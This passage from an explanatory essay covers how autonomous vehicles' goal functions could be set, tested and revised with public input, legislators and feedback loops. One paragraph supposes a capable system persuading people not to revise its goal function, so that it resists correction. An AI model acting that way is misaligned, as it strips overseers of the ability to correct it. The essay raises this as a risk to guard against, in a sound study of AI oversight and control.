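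The rival functions that Aliman and Kester want to run in simulations could also help, by showing people the cases where a rival and the official function differ most. Neither kind of search can find a fault that the attributes don't describe, such as the carnival procession on the pavement. Somebody also has to define what is abhorrent before a computer can look for it.

The remaining test is to release the function and measure people's satisfaction or well-being. A bad weight for crashes would directly affect so few people that a citywide survey would probably miss the error. Satisfaction also depends on rents and the weather, so researchers would have to introduce the function in some towns before others and compare the towns.

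### What people wanted from a self-driving bus

In *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023), Reed, Houghton and colleagues made a first attempt to turn a community's preferences into a goal function. They asked the British public about a self-driving shuttle bus through an online survey and two workshops in London, which had 15 participants in total. They analysed 1,502 survey responses, in which people rated their agreement with 30 statements on a scale from 0 to 10.

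| The bus or its operator should... | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Share data with government investigators after a crash | 8.94 |
| Not break traffic rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| Break traffic rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| Take emergency action for a pedestrian, even at some risk to passengers | 6.96 |
| Put its passengers first if it can't avoid hitting another vehicle | 5.23 |
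| Take more risks to catch up after a traffic jam | 3.39 |

Reed and colleagues combined the ratings into scores for eight values. Trust scored highest, and legality was among the lowest. But when workshop participants ranked the same eight values directly, legality came third, behind the safety of other road users and trust.

The scoring probably explains much of this. Agreeing that the bus should break a rule to prevent a collision lowered the score for legality, while the workshops defined legality as obeying the rules "at all times". Many people seem to want the bus to obey the rules unless safety requires breaking them. Neither a single score nor a rank can express that preference, but a goal function can, by giving rule-breaking a finite penalty.

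Reed and colleagues identified five "ethical red lines" that had broad support. Under these, self-driving vehicles should make roads safer, operate within a clear legal framework, take no risks to save time or money, protect all road users equally, and share data openly, within privacy law, with bodies such as insurers and the police.

An engineer couldn't program these as they stand. Any moving bus takes some risk to save time, and one participant recalled a human driver who had to edge out into a blocked junction to get anywhere. Not everyone supported equal protection, either. One participant would rather endanger a moped rider who was following the bus too closely than a dog in the road. Participants also expected the buses to improve safety but couldn't name a figure. One worried that the buses might be bad at predicting what children do, and would not accept a rise in child deaths.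 Regulators would therefore need separate figures for children as well as a total.

Discussion changed some people's minds without bringing the group closer to agreement. In the first workshop, people's average confidence that self-driving services would benefit them and their community was 5.88 out of 10 both before and after the discussion, but one person's rose from 5 to 8 and another's fell from 4 to 2.

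Reed and colleagues conclude that for many topics, people won't be able to agree on a mathematical description of how vehicles should behave. This disagreement doesn't rule out Aliman and Kester's procedure, which doesn't require everyone to accept the same weights. But someone with authority still has to settle whatever the public leaves open. In a conference abstract with the same title, Reed (2023) says governments would need to closely oversee how goal functions are specified.

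The bus study also proposes simulations that adapt to people's answers. If one person thinks the bus can safely pull out into a gap in traffic, the next person sees a smaller gap. This could find the gap that half of the public accepts, although a regulator might prefer one that nearly everyone accepts.

### The socio-technological feedback loop

Tests will miss some faults, and society's values will change after it approves a function. The Dutch researchers therefore want a repeated cycle of drawing up, deploying, evaluating and revising the function, which they call a socio-technological feedback loop. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) divides the loop into four parts. Each part sets limits for the next and receives reports of problems from it. The table applies the four parts to the car.

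| Part | Who acts | What they do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legislators, policymakers, lawyers | Set the law and the limits on the function | Committees and debates are often one-off exercises |
| Design | Designers, subject experts, representatives of those affected | Choose attributes, collect judgements, write requirements | It is hard to choose whom to involve and to turn values into requirements |
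| Development | Engineers, trainers | Build the function into the car, train staff, check the result | Engineers may make moral choices to fill gaps in the design |
| Operation | Operators, users | Set the car up for a particular place, supervise it, report incidents | Methods for this last-minute set-up are lacking |

*Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) describes how a military system would be approved. A formal body, probably the government, picks a team whose members all have a mandate to decide. They might include legislators, lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and campaign groups. The team lists the ways the system could cause unintended harm and states the relevant goals and values. It then decides whether the system needs a mathematical model of harm or whether simple rules are enough. If tests show that the system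 keeps unintended harm below an acceptable level, the team declares it fit for initial use and checks it again periodically. Elands and colleagues acknowledge that no institution yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should.

Most of this is still a plan. Gros and colleagues have done part of the design work: they estimated weights and tested their predictions. In December 2025, they said their next steps were to put the function through the loop and to show people its decisions with reasons. Elands and colleagues called the loop "still heavily under research" in 2023, and a year later Heijnen and colleagues were testing its methods on realistic cases. Reed and colleagues consulted the public but did not produce a formula.

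### If people kept rejecting decisions about responsibility

Suppose a car must severely injure either a child who ran into the road or a 30-year-old on a pedestrian crossing, and the options are otherwise identical. In the driving study's critical weights, the child's full responsibility counts 0 and the child's age −1.30, while the adult's lack of responsibility counts −1.89 and the adult's age −1.77. The adult's total of −3.66 is lower than the child's −1.30, so the car hits the child.

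If people kept rejecting such decisions, the operators would report the decisions and their scores. Investigators would first check that the car had recognised the child, because new weights can't correct a fault in its vision. The designers would then look for a pattern in the complaints. Gros and colleagues say repeated disagreement over responsibility might mean the function needs non-linear terms, interactions between attributes or new attributes. Their participants already had doubts about responsibility, with only 15 per cent saying a car should always consider it and 8 per cent saying it never should.

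An interaction could stop carelessness from counting against children. A careless child would then get the same −1.89 as a blameless one, for a total of −3.19. That is still better than −3.66, so the car would still hit the child. The poorly estimated age weights also contribute to this result, so researchers would have to measure them again.

Legislators would have to be involved too, since German and EU law forbid a car to weigh people by age when lives are at risk. If the designers removed age from the function, they could not treat careless children differently from careless adults. They could remove responsibility as well, but the two options would then tie, and the legislature would have to decide what the car does in a tie. Whatever the choice, the engineers would need to repeat the whole search for abhorrent answers, because a change that fixes one decision can spoil others.

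### Who proposes, who enacts and who pays

In Aliman and Kester's scheme for large public systems, the legislature passes laws, and the organisation that operates the system writes a goal function that complies with them. The manufacturer tests the system's safety and security before release and throughout its life. The system also records the outcomes it predicted for the alternatives it rejected, so that courts can examine these predictions later.

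This gives operators a lot of power. A taxi company could decide how to weigh a minute of a passenger's time against the risk to a pedestrian, as long as no law forbade its choice. In their 2021 paper, Reed, Leiman and colleagues wanted elected legislators to enact the function. Their approach is more convincing here, because pedestrians never agreed to the company's terms. Operators could still propose weights, and choose between sporty and comfortable driving within the function's limits.

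Public weights make it easier to establish who made a mistake, but they could leave a victim without compensation. Under fault-based law, an injured person may have to prove somebody was negligent. If the car perceived the scene correctly and applied the enacted weights, the manufacturer can say it did what the law required, and the victim cannot normally sue the legislature for passing a bad law. Reed and colleagues want insurance to compensate victims. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 took this approach by making the insurer pay first and letting it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

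Researchers in Groningen are developing a way to rate how much say the public has over autonomous systems. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's model, described in *Autonomous systems should be fairer and more democratic* (Vos, 2025), gives a system one to five stars for democratic control. A system can earn a higher rating if citizens can file objections, if they can see the values behind it, and if the organisation using it consults citizen panels. Veluwenkamp is using smart traffic lights as a case study. These lights may decide whether cyclists get priority in a downpour, or lorries during the sugar beet harvest, but citizens can't easily challenge these decisions and no politician is accountable for them.

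The model was still in development in September 2025. It could reveal that a company wrote its goal function in private, but it rates the procedure, not the function's content, so a city could earn five stars and still adopt weights that treat a minority unjustly. A single rating could also hide which condition a system fails. This matters because someone injured by a car needs a way to object more than they need a citizen panel. The city should therefore publish the result for each condition as well as the stars.

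### When the system changes its judges

Living with a system may change the standards by which people judge it. Heijnen and colleagues recommend regular reviews partly because people and AI systems adapt to each other. Suppose the function's penalty for mounting a kerb starts at 5, and familiarity lowers the public's preferred penalty by a fifth before each annual revision. The penalty falls to 4, then 3.2, and is about 0.5 after ten revisions. Cars would then mount kerbs for almost any reason, even though every survey was accurate and no single change looked alarming.

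Some of this change may come from learning, if people feared the cars and then found that they harmed nobody. Researchers can look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, such as injuries and the number of people who have stopped walking along the street. They can also compare towns with and without the cars, and compare each new function with the original. A legislature could then see the total drift over ten years and decide whether it approves.

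Deliberate influence is more dangerous. A capable system that maximises the current function may predict that a revision will lead to results that score worse under that function. It then has a reason to persuade people not to revise it. Banning the system from changing its own function would not prevent this persuasion. A general-purpose agent that writes news summaries and answers questions has the means to persuade people, unlike a car. The people who run the evaluation therefore need sources of information that the system doesn't control.

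### Too slow to prevent harm, or too easy to capture

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined an automatic bottle factory that maximises production. By the time its owner learns that it should have stopped six months earlier, unsaleable bottles have bankrupted the business. Aliman and Kester use this example to argue that people may understand what a fast machine is doing only after it has done damage. They also worry that central regulation could add bureaucracy that cannot keep up with the technology.

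Heijnen and colleagues classify the goal function as a slow form of control, meaning that a change takes more than a day to affect behaviour. If 100,000 cars each make 20 trips a day, a bad weight affects at least 2 million trips before a correction takes effect, and 60 million if the revision takes a month.

Aliman and Kester suggest connecting people and machines more closely, for example by feeding measurements of people's bodily reactions into the function in real time. This might help a machine detect distress sooner, but it would also give it a direct incentive to alter those reactions. They acknowledge the risks to privacy and security. The method would be of little use in a crash at the kerb, which may be over before anyone's pulse changes.

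Stopping a system and revising its function would be better handled separately. Heijnen and colleagues list controls that work in under ten seconds, such as a remote operator taking over. A regulator could also be allowed to withdraw a new function overnight and restore the previous one, while changes to the weights would go through the legislature. Releasing each function to a few hundred cars first would limit the harm from a mistake missed in testing.

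If anyone could get the function revised within a week, a taxi firm would keep asking for more weight on journey time, and pedestrians would have to oppose it every time. Heijnen and colleagues warn that some participants may co-opt others, and that lack of time and money may keep relevant people away. Emergency restrictions should therefore be easy to impose but expire unless the legislature confirms them, while loosening a limit should require public notice and a full set of tests.

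Switching off a system can also cause harm. In an example from Elands and colleagues, armed drones are attacking a military compound while refugees walk towards it. If the commander switches off the defence system, the drones can get through, and the refugees who arrive first have no shelter. For systems like this, the approving body has to decide in advance what the system will do when someone withdraws its goal function.

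### Options and values that nobody listed

Aliman and Kester concede that any moral model is inherently limited because its designers assume they know all the relevant options, parameters or outcomes before deployment. People often respond to a moral problem by inventing a new option, and they may also discover a value they had not considered or drop one they started with. Aliman and Kester therefore call their models "ephemeral approximative shadows of morality" that people will have to keep updating.

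The residents of the narrow street might, for example, close it to cars so that the choice between the cyclist and the pavement never arises. No weighting of the car's manoeuvres could produce that solution. The bus survey also asked about continuous surveillance of passengers, which raises a privacy concern that none of the driving study's six attributes can represent.

Updating the function lets a society add privacy once people have noticed the problem, but it doesn't help those the old function has already harmed. Elands and colleagues want a human operator to take over in cases the function doesn't cover and decide whether to continue. This can be hard. In their drone example, the commander loses her video of the refugees and switches the defence system to fully automatic because it can still receive information from the observation drone. If the system then meets a situation its function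 doesn't cover, it has to hand control back to someone who can't see what is happening.

A fixed list can still be good enough for a narrow task such as driving. Driving changes slowly, and a function that handles familiar streets well may prevent many injuries even if it doesn't cover events such as carnivals.

A deployed system also could not score some options, such as not deploying it. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) argues that governance should begin by asking whether to use a system at all, because people who consider responsibility only after development has begun will already have made many choices implicitly. The team that approves a goal function should therefore be able to reject the system as well as change the function's weights.
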